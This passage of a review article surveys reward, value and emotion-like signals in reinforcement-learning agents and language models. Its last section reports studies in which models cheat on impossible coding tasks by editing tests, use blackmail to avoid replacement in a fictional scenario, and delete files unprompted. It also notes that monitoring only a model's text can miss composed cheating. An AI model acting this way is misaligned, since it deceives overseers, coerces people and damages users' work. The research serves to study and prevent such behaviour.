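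*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2027; released in July 2026) compares agents with and without such a bonus. The bonus rewarded an agent for reaching states that it could not yet predict well. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agents reached a goal, averaged over ten runs.

| Grid world | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
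|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Lava crossing | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Choice between a safe goal and a better, risky one | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the two lava worlds, exploring led the curious agents into the lava. In the last world, they chose the better goal every time, while agents without the bonus chose it 73 per cent of the time. Prasad had selected the training settings so that ordinary agents could learn these tasks, although they still did poorly with moving obstacles. The results therefore show how a bonus can harm performance when an agent doesn't need it. They provide little evidence about tasks with very rare rewards, for which designers invented these bonuses.

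A curious agent can also get stuck watching a source of noise. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that finds a television showing static and never stops watching. *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) rewards an agent for how much an observation changes its model of the world, instead of for its failure to predict the observation. For example, an agent that predicts a 50 per cent chance of heads when a coin is tossed is wrong by 0.5 on every toss. But after 10 tosses with 5 heads, another head moves its estimate from 50 to 54.5 per cent, and after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, another moves it by only 0.05 percentage points, so a reward for learning fades.

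Pan and colleagues designed their method for teams of agents that can't communicate. Each agent estimates what the others intend and uses the estimate to choose which surprises to attend to. The method gives these estimates little weight early in training, when they are unreliable. It did better than earlier methods on three sets of tasks with rare rewards. Dubey and colleagues point out that curiosity also makes poor use of the rewards an agent has already found. Aspirations make use of those rewards and could complement curiosity.

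### Agents with disorder-like behaviour

Prasad's main experiments altered one part of an agent at a time to imitate seven psychological disorders. The agents continuously calculated six appraisals, including coping potential, which fell when more threats came into view. In five of the disorders, Prasad changed the reward as follows:

| Label | Change to the reward | Behaviour measured | Unaltered agent | Strongest change | After removal |
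|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the better, risky goal | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Mania | Penalty when threats are out of view | Deaths | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Compulsive checking | Shrinking bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Depression | Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that are steps forward | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
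| Addiction | Bonus for each step on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The other two changes were a shock on the short route to the goal, to imitate trauma, and a lower discount factor, to imitate impulsivity.

The avoidance, perseveration and recklessness in the table were mostly built into the agents. An agent that loses reward whenever it sees a threat will learn to avoid threats, and one that earns a bonus for checking will learn to check. Prasad accepts this and treats these results only as a sign that the changes work as intended. Compulsive checking still took some tuning to produce. A penalty for uncertainty made the agent check less often. A bonus that did not shrink had no effect when it was small, and when it was large enough, the agent returned to the checkpoint endlessly and never reached the goal.

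The agent may have acted recklessly to escape the step penalty rather than because it was drawn to danger. At its strongest, the mania setting penalized the agent by up to 0.3 per step, so ten steps could add up to a penalty of 3, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. Walking into lava ended the episode, so an agent that died quickly may have been limiting its total penalty. Similarly, an agent in a maze loses its reason to hurry when the penalty for each step is removed.

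For anxiety, Prasad also tested whether the penalty had to depend on threats being in view. In three control versions, the agents received penalties of similar size and frequency that did not. These agents avoided the risky route at most 20 per cent of the time, while the agents with the original penalty always avoided it. The avoidance therefore depended on the link between penalty and threat, not just on losing reward. Giving the appraisals to the agent's critic without changing the reward produced none of the disorders. This agrees with the evidence from baselines, since the critic helps the agent learn but does not define what it is learning to do.

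Prasad argues that other findings emerged without being designed in, including that mania is the mirror image of anxiety on a map of the agents' behaviour. The map has one axis for pursuing reward and another for avoiding threats. Anxiety lies at (0, 1) and mania at (1, −0.2), so they are almost at right angles rather than opposite each other. Even a mirror image would not be very surprising, because one setting punishes what the other leaves unpunished.

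Prasad also tested removal by restoring the normal reward in the most severely altered agents and continuing training. Mania, checking and addiction disappeared, but anxiety and trauma mostly persisted. The average of 0.20 for anxiety is what one recovery among the five agents would produce. An agent that always takes the safe route never finds out that the risky one no longer carries a penalty. So if removing an affect-like reward after training changes nothing, an experimenter can't conclude that the reward had no effect.

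Rewarding the avoidant agents for reaching the risky goal did not help, because they never went there to receive the reward. Prasad then penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero, to imitate exposure therapy. Afterwards, the anxious agents chose the risky goal 93 per cent of the time, and the traumatised ones took the short route 90 per cent of the time. Both groups kept doing so in the original world, where the penalty no longer applied.

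The settings also interacted. Adding impulsivity to mania reduced the death rate from at least 70 per cent to zero. Prasad suggests that an impatient agent won't make the several moves needed to reach the lava, and predicts that impulsivity will also make manic risk-taking less deadly in people. But if the manic agents entered the lava to escape a penalty, their behaviour is a poor guide to people with mania.

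Depression and addiction also appeared in agents that learned from three-dimensional images and had no appraisals, so both depended only on the reward. Anxiety could not appear there, because the unaltered agents already took the safe route every time.

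## Value and prediction-error signals inside trained language models

GRPO trains a language model without a critic, so no separate network estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. The model may still form such an estimate internally. Nobody designed that signal, so researchers have to find it before they can remove or alter it. In 2026 four groups reported such signals in language models, and three found that changing the signal made a model more or less likely to abandon its current approach.

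### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Each position in the list is called a unit.

A probe is a small program that learns to predict some quantity from a language model's hidden states. To build one that predicts success, researchers record the hidden states while the model works on many problems and note which problems it gets right. They train the probe on some of the problems and test it on the rest. A common score, the AUC, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

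The simplest method is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a hidden state has two units, with average activity of (4, 1) when the model is doing well and (1, 3) when it is doing badly. The difference, (3, −2), is a direction. A new state's score is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A state of (3, 1) scores 9 − 2 = 7, and a state of (1, 2) scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the first looks more like a state in which the model is doing well.

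A probe's accuracy can show that the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. A probe could also predict success from features that correlate with easy problems, such as short questions. Researchers therefore intervene on the activity while the model runs. Ablation sets chosen units to zero, and steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state. For example, adding half of the probe direction (3, −2) to the state (1, 2) gives (2.5, 1), which raises the probe's output from −1 to 5.5.

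Both interventions can give misleading results. Setting a unit to zero may move it far from its usual level, and later layers may then fail because their input is unlike anything in training. Steering can also push activity outside its normal range. Even when it doesn't, it shows only that a direction can change what the model does, and the model's own variation along that direction may be too small to affect behaviour. Steering is used here to test mechanism, and it is not the strongest way to control a model. In a comparison of methods on two Gemma models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting for the desired behaviour worked better than every other method.

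### Predicting success before the answer begins

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to estimate value, which in their experiments is the probability that the model will reach the right answer. They used temporal-difference learning, with each token as a step. The only reward was the final grade, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

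To find out how few units the probe needed, Xu and colleagues ranked the units by the total size of the probe's weights on them and disconnected the lowest-ranked ones. With 99 per cent of the units disconnected, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining units "value neurons", by analogy with neurons in the brain, and found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models and on mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks. These few units are enough for the probe's predictions, but the other units may carry copies of the same information.

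When the probe read the hidden state after the question but before the first word of the answer, its predictions were modest, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two tests. Question length alone gave 0.62, and in the smallest model it predicted better than the value units on both tests. The models' ratings of their own confidence gave only 0.52. Once a model had finished its answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8. The early signal may therefore be largely an estimate of how hard the question is, which becomes an estimate of how the attempt is going as the model writes its answer.

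Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created these units. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1 per cent of units in a base model with the top 1 per cent in two models trained from it by reinforcement learning. In each comparison, about 45 per cent of the units were the same, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance.

### Zeroing the value units

The ablation experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers. The model normally got 75.2 per cent right on a mathematics test. Xu and colleagues zeroed 1 per cent of the units in one early layer at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterwards.

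| Layer | Value units | Random units | Units that predict the next token | Largest weights | Largest weights and activity combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The damage was much smaller on tests of factual recall. After the ablation in layer 2, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on school mathematics and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on science questions. It rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units may be specific to reward.

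The difference could also arise because a mathematics solution takes many steps, while recalling a fact takes only a few words. If an ablation did general damage that left each step 99 per cent reliable, a one-step answer would hardly suffer, but a 100-step solution would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The recall test also used only layer 2, where the ablation did the least harm to mathematics. Testing recall after the ablation in layer 5, which left almost no correct mathematics solutions, would be more demanding.

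Xu and colleagues also note that the value units may overlap with the few units in large language models that have far greater activity than the rest. Zeroing one of those can break a model whatever information the unit carries. Of the comparison sets in the table, the one chosen partly for high activity did the most damage. In extra tests on layer 2, Xu and colleagues zeroed four other sets of units that earlier research had linked to abnormally large activity or influence. The most damaging of these reduced accuracy only to 65.8 per cent, compared with 37.0 for the value units. They still list the overlap as unresolved, along with whether a probe trained on different answers would pick the same units. The 45 per cent overlap between a base model and its descendants doesn't rule out the high-activity explanation, because units with very large activity would probably also sit in the same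 positions in those models.

The ablation probably removed much more than an estimate of success, since accuracy was only 1.2 per cent afterwards. A model that had lost only that estimate might give up too early or fail to notice a mistake, but it should still be able to add and multiply. In rats, lesions of the basolateral amygdala had a narrower effect, removing only the faster learning that follows a surprise.

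### Errors from one step to the next

Xu and colleagues also looked for units that track prediction errors, and they call these units "dopamine neurons". They divided each solution into paragraphs, had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often it succeeded. If 8 of 10 continuations that start before a paragraph succeed, but only 3 of 10 that start after it do, the paragraph has a temporal-difference error of −0.5 and probably contains a mistake.

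A second probe learned to predict these errors from the average activity during each paragraph, again needing only a small share of the units. Xu and colleagues trained and tested it only on paragraphs with an error above 0.3 in either direction, and the correlation between predicted and actual errors, averaged over all layers, was 0.28. With a cut-off of 0.1, it was 0.15. In the examples they show, the activity of one unit in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a decisive step and dips when it makes a logical mistake, but an average correlation of this size means that most units and paragraphs fit this pattern less closely.

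The signal was strong enough to improve the model's answers. At the end of each paragraph, a program had the model write four versions of the next one and kept the version the probe scored highest. Across three models, this raised accuracy on the mathematics test to 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program picked a version at random and 67.3 per cent when the model itself judged which version was correct.

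Xu and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of unit are connected by zeroing the top 20 per cent of value units in earlier layers. This moved the peaks and dips of the layer 5 unit, whereas zeroing a random 20 per cent of units barely changed them. However, zeroing 1 per cent of the value units had already ruined much of the model's reasoning, so zeroing 20 per cent probably disturbed many later units, whatever they responded to. The experiment also didn't remove the prediction-error units, so it can't show what the model would lose without them.

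### A value axis from guessing games

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a single direction instead of a set of units. They began with 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", with only +1 or −1 as feedback. The player guesses wrong at first, then discovers the criterion and meets it on the first attempt in every later paragraph. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the conversations, so Jiang and colleagues could choose when the player discovered the criterion.

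They fed the conversations to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and recorded its activity during the first paragraph after the discovery. At the start of that paragraph, the player knows the criterion but has not yet met it. Once the dash appears, the player is certain to succeed. The value axis is the model's average activity after the dash appears minus its average activity before, across all the conversations.

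With 25 new criteria, the axis separated the tokens before and after success with an AUC above 0.95. But in both the new and old games, the tokens after success also come later in the paragraph, so some of that score could reflect position. Jiang and colleagues accept that the axis may also contain artifacts of how they built it, so its behaviour on other tasks is better evidence.

One such task was a set of 455 competition mathematics problems. After the model answered, Jiang and colleagues asked it whether the answer was correct and filled in its reply as "yes" or "no". Activity along the axis was higher on "yes". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, activity was higher on "no", so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. Activity was lower in solutions that contained phrases such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake", and dropped sharply just before the phrase appeared.

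On programming problems, activity was higher for correct solutions than for corrupted ones. The largest differences came from shuffling the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and replacing variable names with single letters (0.69); bugs and syntax errors made less difference. Since renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, the axis probably responds partly to how orderly the code looks.

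### Persisting and backtracking

Jiang and colleagues then steered the model while it worked. When they added the value axis, the model more often predicted that its unfinished solution would turn out right, and it backtracked less. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. Adding the axis also made the model's programs shorter, with fewer comments, while subtracting it produced long, rambling comments that explained the reasoning.

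Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found similar results in three models of 32 billion parameters, in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it proposed an answer, then computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activity for low ratings from the average for high ratings. Adding this direction after a proposal shortened the remaining reasoning by an average of 1,323 tokens and reduced the number of further proposals by 4.18. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy hardly changed.

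The average obscures how much timing mattered. When Cheng and colleagues raised one model's confidence from the first token, its accuracy on hard competition problems fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent. When they waited until it had written 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2 per cent. Doubt seems most valuable early in a solution, when a mistake affects everything after it.

Persistence and backtracking in a language model resemble exploiting and exploring in an animal. A model that continues with its current method is like an animal that stays at a berry bush, and one that writes "Wait" is like an animal that leaves to look for another. The resemblance is loose, because much of this backtracking doesn't lead to a new answer. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the models were mostly checking an answer they had already found. Only one distinct answer appeared in 84 to 89 per cent of solutions,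 although the models proposed it about five to nine times before they stopped.

The value axis also works differently from an inverse temperature. A language model already has an inverse temperature for choosing its next token, which the operator sets from outside. Suppose the next word can only be "Wait" or "So". Halving the inverse temperature takes the square root of the odds:

| Chance of "Wait" before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of "Wait" after |
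|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

More randomness makes backtracking less common when it was likely and more common when it was unlikely. Steering the model towards low value makes backtracking more common in general. This steering shifts the model's preference towards leaving its current approach, without making every choice noisier. Noisier decisions were the better explanation for why rats left food patches early when their locus coeruleus was more active.

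The value axis's trigger is closer to the one in Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory, in which an animal starts to search when its current task stops being worthwhile. Activity along the axis falls before the model backtracks, and artificially lowering it produces more backtracking. Both findings are in the direction expected of a counterpart. But Cheng and colleagues point out that successful steering doesn't guarantee that models use the direction to the same extent on their own. In one of their three models, steering along the confidence direction worked even though the natural level of activity along it didn't correlate with whether the model settled on an answer.

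### How preference training moves the axis

If the axis represents value, training a model to prefer something should raise the value the model assigns to it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses and adjusts a model's weights to make the better one in each pair more likely. They trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list.

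Before training, the rewarded word had the highest activity along the axis in 21 per cent of trials, close to chance, and afterwards it ranked highest in 36.2 per cent. The increase occurred for 44 of the 50 words and carried over to ordinary sentences. When a trained copy had to use its rewarded word in variable names, it also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as happened under positive steering. Copies that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

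The axis explains only a small part of what the copies learned. They picked the rewarded word 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent, but it had the highest internal value in just over a third of trials. In ten of the copies, training barely changed how often the rewarded word ranked highest in the user's list (19.3 per cent of trials before, 20.2 per cent after), while in the model's own response the figure rose from 24.1 to 35.9 per cent. Steering a word's value upwards in the list also did not make the original model choose it more often. A Q-learning agent compares values before it chooses, whereas the value here seems to rise after the model has chosen a word, so the axis is closer to a state value than to an action value.

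Jiang and colleagues built a second axis from the contrast between the paragraph that first earned approval and the one after it. Unlike the first axis, this one influenced the model's choices. Steering a listed word upwards along it made the model pick that word 44.1 per cent of the time, up from 37.7 per cent. They suggest that the axis represents how likely something is to earn the user's approval. A model may therefore represent what is worth choosing separately from how its current attempt is going.

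Other kinds of training also change where text falls on the value axis. Training on a set of school math problems raised the internal value of correct answers to new problems of the same kind, but not of correct answers to problems from a harder set. Among real user queries, the post-trained Qwen model assigned low value to politically sensitive questions, such as "is Taiwan China?", and high value to requests to extract facts from a text. The base model showed no such pattern.

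Jiang and colleagues also built a value axis for a larger model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company as a sign that it was being tested. Activity along this axis was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for prompts that mentioned the company than for ordinary prompts. Before that training, the difference was almost zero. The increase would be a sign of reward-seeking if the model had come to associate tests with reward, but the tests may simply have had clearer criteria for success.

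### Reward and punishment in a maze

The text in all of these tasks contains many words that people associate with success and failure. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to remove those associations by using reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze of emoji. A ruler gave a reward of 20, a card index gave −10, and each step onto a receipt gave −0.1. These emoji have few emotional associations, although *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* calls the maze only "mostly" neutral.

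After training, Han and colleagues recorded the models' activity on moves that led to each symbol. They calculated the reward direction as the average activity for the ruler minus the average for the other two symbols, and calculated the punishment direction the same way for the card index. They then added these directions to models doing tasks unrelated to mazes.

The punishment direction made models describe themselves in more negative terms, express less certainty, backtrack to a pathological degree and refuse requests. It raised the probability of words for failure and impossibility. It also aligned with directions for negative emotions, like those that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues describe in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). The reward direction had the opposite effects. Activity along the two directions also differed between right and wrong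 answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even when the model was equally confident in them. Han and colleagues call the result a "functional welfare" axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. This does not settle whether such an axis plays the role of valence.

The two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine of about −0.85 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). Part of this follows from the method. Subtracting the average activity for the other two symbols would give a cosine of −0.5 even if the activity for the three symbols were merely different, with each pair equally far apart. Han and colleagues therefore also computed the directions by subtracting only the receipt's activity. Three equally different symbols would then give +0.5, but the directions still pointed opposite ways.

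*functional-wellbeing*, an outside replication by davidafrica, has had mixed results so far. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the cosine in later layers was −0.86. It was +0.15 early in training, so the opposition developed as the model learned the task. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the cosine in later layers was −0.54, which is only slightly stronger than equally different symbols would produce. For a Llama model that never mastered the maze, it was +0.09.

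Han and colleagues tested what the directions depend on by swapping the symbols, so that a formerly punished emoji now earned the reward. The effects followed the reward and not the emoji, so a hidden association between rulers and success can't explain them. The effects also held across model families and sizes and with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The most informative control replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to copy example moves and never receives a reward. The effects largely persisted, so they don't depend on anything specific to reinforcement learning. Learning to move toward one symbol and avoid another seems to be enough to produce them.

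To test whether the axis existed before maze training, Han and colleagues took the directions from the maze-trained models and added them to the original models. Sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal changed in the same ways as in the trained models. The original models had never learned that any symbol was good or bad, and their activity along the axis did not distinguish the symbols. Yet their later layers already turned activity along it into doubt or confidence. Maze training had apparently connected the symbols to an existing axis. The effects also appeared in models that had only learned to predict text, which suggests that the axis comes from human writing about success and failure.

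This agrees with the overlap between the value units of base and trained models, and it may explain why Jiang and colleagues found a similar axis without training the model on any game. But similar effects don't prove the directions are the same. A researcher could check by building both in one model and measuring the angle between them.

### Signals that do not teach the network

In animals, the best-established role of prediction error is to change what the animal does next time. None of these experiments shows a signal with that role in a language model. During training, a program grades the answer and computes the change to the weights, and neither step uses the model's internal estimate of its chances. Under the GRPO formula, for example, an answer graded 1 in a group that averages 0.6 gets the same advantage whether the model's value units predicted success or failure. Once a released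 model's weights are fixed, even an accurate error signal can't make a lasting change to the model.

The units that follow prediction errors thus resemble dopamine more in what they respond to than in their effects. The value axis makes a model persist or turn back within a single answer, which is more like the immediate effect of dopamine on licking that Hennig and colleagues reported in mice.

A signal could still control learning within the context. A model playing the guessing game has to give up an idea after a −1, and some internal activity must determine how readily it does so. An experimenter could test whether the value axis is involved by steering the model only when it receives feedback and measuring how much its next guess differs from its last. The experiments so far changed how confidently a model pursued a problem, which is different from changing how much it learns from one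 piece of evidence.

The removal test also remains open for the axis. Steering adds to or subtracts from the hidden state h, but an experimenter can instead delete its component along the axis:

h ← h − (h · v)v

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and h · v is the activity along it. Everything at right angles to the axis stays as it was, so this does less collateral damage than zeroing whole units. If the axis regulates persistence, the model should still be able to do each step of a problem but should no longer backtrack at the right moments. A general collapse like the one in layer 5 would suggest that the axis carries much else.

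Developers could choose to use such a signal in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that their probes could supply rewards for individual steps in further training, whereas GRPO gives each answer a single grade. The model's own estimate of its progress would then affect its weights. The researchers warn that a probe measures value under the model's current behaviour and may need retraining once that behaviour changes.

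## Emotion-like states and reward hacking in language models

Steering a language model towards low value makes it quicker to abandon its current approach. On an ordinary problem, the next approach may work better. But when a task has no honest solution, the only approach that earns the reward is to cheat. For example, if a coding agent's tests contradict each other, it can still pass them by editing them. This is reward hacking, scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure is supposed to check. Two groups have used impossible coding tasks to test whether emotion-like activity in a model makes it more likely to cheat.

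### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average for all 171, which gave them a direction in the model's activity for that emotion. They also removed from each direction the main patterns of variation in the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, which have more to do with topic and style than emotion.

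The directions respond to what a text means and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. Only the dose differs between versions. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, activity along the "afraid" direction increases and activity along the "calm" direction falls.

The main axis of variation among the 171 directions runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounts for 26 per cent of the variation, and the second axis accounts for 15 per cent. For 45 of the emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues could compare these axes with ratings that people gave in an earlier study. The first axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. They did not find this surprising, since a much simpler program that represents words by how people use them might produce a similar map. The map is evidence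 that the model has learned how emotions relate to each other, which it could do without using them to make decisions.

To test whether the directions influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair, and converted its choices into chess-style Elo scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and to reject those that activated the "hostile" direction (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read half of the activities raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. A gain of 212 points raises the chance that the model chooses an activity over an equally rated one from 50 to 77 per cent. Steering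 a listed word along Jiang and colleagues' value axis had no such effect.

However, these were stated preferences, and the model never had to do any of the activities. In an outside assessment included in Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Eleos AI Research found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose to do.

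### Desperation and cheating

In one of the impossible tasks, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit too short for any general solution. All the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut fast enough to pass the tests, but the shortcut did not work for lists in general. Sofroniew and colleagues report that activity along the "desperate" direction was low during the model's first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered the shortcut and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

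Steering showed that the desperation direction could also cause cheating. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards desperation raised the rate from about 5 to about 70 per cent, while steering towards calm lowered it. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced calm, the model's text became agitated, with outbursts in capitals and questions such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Adding desperation raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the text stayed composed and methodical, and monitoring only the text for signs of distress would have missed these cases.

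A similar pattern appears in Claude Mythos Preview. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model tried to prove an inequality that has no proof. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose through the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial case. In another, a broken tool returned nothing, whatever the model did. Activity along the "frustrated" direction peaked within roughly the first dozen commands, while "desperate" activity rose gradually over 847 attempts. These are single transcripts, but the sequence resembles how an animal that loses an expected reward first tries harder and later looks for alternatives.

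Sofroniew and colleagues also used a fictional scenario in which an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 worked as a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised this to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

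Valence alone can't explain the results. Nervousness is unpleasant, yet reducing activity along the "nervous" direction increased blackmail, as if the model had lost its hesitation. Moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail. With stronger steering, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, and so gave up the leverage it could have used to avoid being replaced.

Positive emotion-like states can also make a model more likely to take destructive actions. Anthropic studied such actions in an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, including deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more of these actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion directions were more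 active on average just before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think.

Anthropic suggests that positive states push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. If so, calm may discourage cheating after repeated failure but encourage careless damage at other times. The two results come from different models, so a single model may not show both effects. Still, a developer who steered a model towards calm to prevent cheating would need to check that it had not become more careless.

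### No lasting mood

The emotion directions mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions, and afterwards they may go back to reflecting Claude's own part in the conversation. Activity along these directions just before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional content, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message.

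Earlier text has some influence on a model's later emotion-related activity. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says that things in their marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. As the model processed the party description, activity along the "happy" direction in its later layers still differed between the two versions. But they found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state stored in persistent activity. They point out that a language model doesn't necessarily need such a stored state, because it can use earlier text whenever it produces a token.

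An animal that keeps a running average of its rewards can forget the individual meals and still have the average. A language model whose desperation rises over repeated failures may instead work out how badly things have gone from the transcript each time. If so, deleting the failure messages should remove most of the desperation, and a new session should start without any.

A mood would also affect behavior unrelated to its causes, as the failure counter in Scheutz's robot does. To test for something similar in a language model, an experimenter could let the model fail repeatedly at one task, then give it an unrelated task and see whether it cheats sooner than usual. If it does, the experimenter could repeat the test with the failures deleted from the transcript, to check whether the effect depends on the model rereading them.

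### A direction for tasks that go badly

The word "desperate" covers both a feeling and the kind of situation that causes it. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tried to capture the situation. Language models wrote short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup, in which the work was going either well or badly. The instructions forbade the models to mention emotions or say how the task was going, so the stories had to show this through concrete events. Subtracting the average activity for the good stories from the average for the bad ones gave a direction called "task badness". None of the stories involved cheating, so the direction can't simply be a cheating detector.

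They then showed each model a failed test result with a sentence that gave the number of times its fix had failed and the number of seconds the test had taken. Activity along the direction rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten failures. It did not rise comparably with the number of seconds, so larger numbers alone do not explain the increase.

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks from ImpossibleBench. Each task contains tests that contradict each other, and the instructions prohibit changing them, so an honest model should report that the task is impossible. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 runs in which the model cheated with 48 in which it did not. In the ten turns before the model first edited a test, task badness rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the length of the hidden state. In the honest runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage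 points.

The increase in task badness predicted cheating better than any particular level did, distinguishing cheating runs from honest ones with an AUC of 0.77. But 73 per cent of honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs began to cheat. After the model cheated, task badness fell to 0.8 per cent by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks, while it was still 5.6 per cent at the end of honest runs.

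### How the dose changes cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered the model by adding or subtracting the direction at one layer. They measured the dose as a fraction of the hidden state's length, so a dose of −0.25 subtracts a vector a quarter as long as the hidden state. The table shows how often the model cheated on two tasks. The last column covers only the runs of the first task in which the model didn't cheat. It shows the share of the model's replies to a rejected solution that pointed out the contradiction in the tests.

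| Dose | Cheating on the first task | Cheating on the second task | Replies that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – | 10% |
| −0.375 | 10% | – | 54% |
| −0.25 | 39% | – | 99% |
| −0.125 | 83% | – | – |
| 0 | 97% | 41% | – |
| +0.125 | – | 75% | – |
| +0.25 | – | 87% | – |

At steering strengths between −0.25 and +0.25, the model always identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but steering changed what it did next. At −0.25, in runs where it never cheated, the model kept trying honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. When it did cheat, it started at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. At +0.25, it stopped trying honest fixes sooner and wrote more about frustration and failure.

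In this range, task badness works much like the signal that prompts an animal to leave a patch that no longer yields food. Cheating is therefore one result of a more general tendency to switch approaches, a tendency that could be useful on tasks that can be solved without cheating.

The effect also depended on the direction used. At a dose of −0.25, a random direction left cheating at its usual 97 per cent. Nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, lowered it to 83 per cent, a direction for impossible tasks to 80 per cent, and a direction for hard tasks that were still progressing to 77 per cent. Desperation lowered it to 64 per cent and task badness to 39 per cent. With the sign of the dose reversed, task badness and desperation had similar effects on the second task, raising cheating to 87 and 83 per cent respectively.

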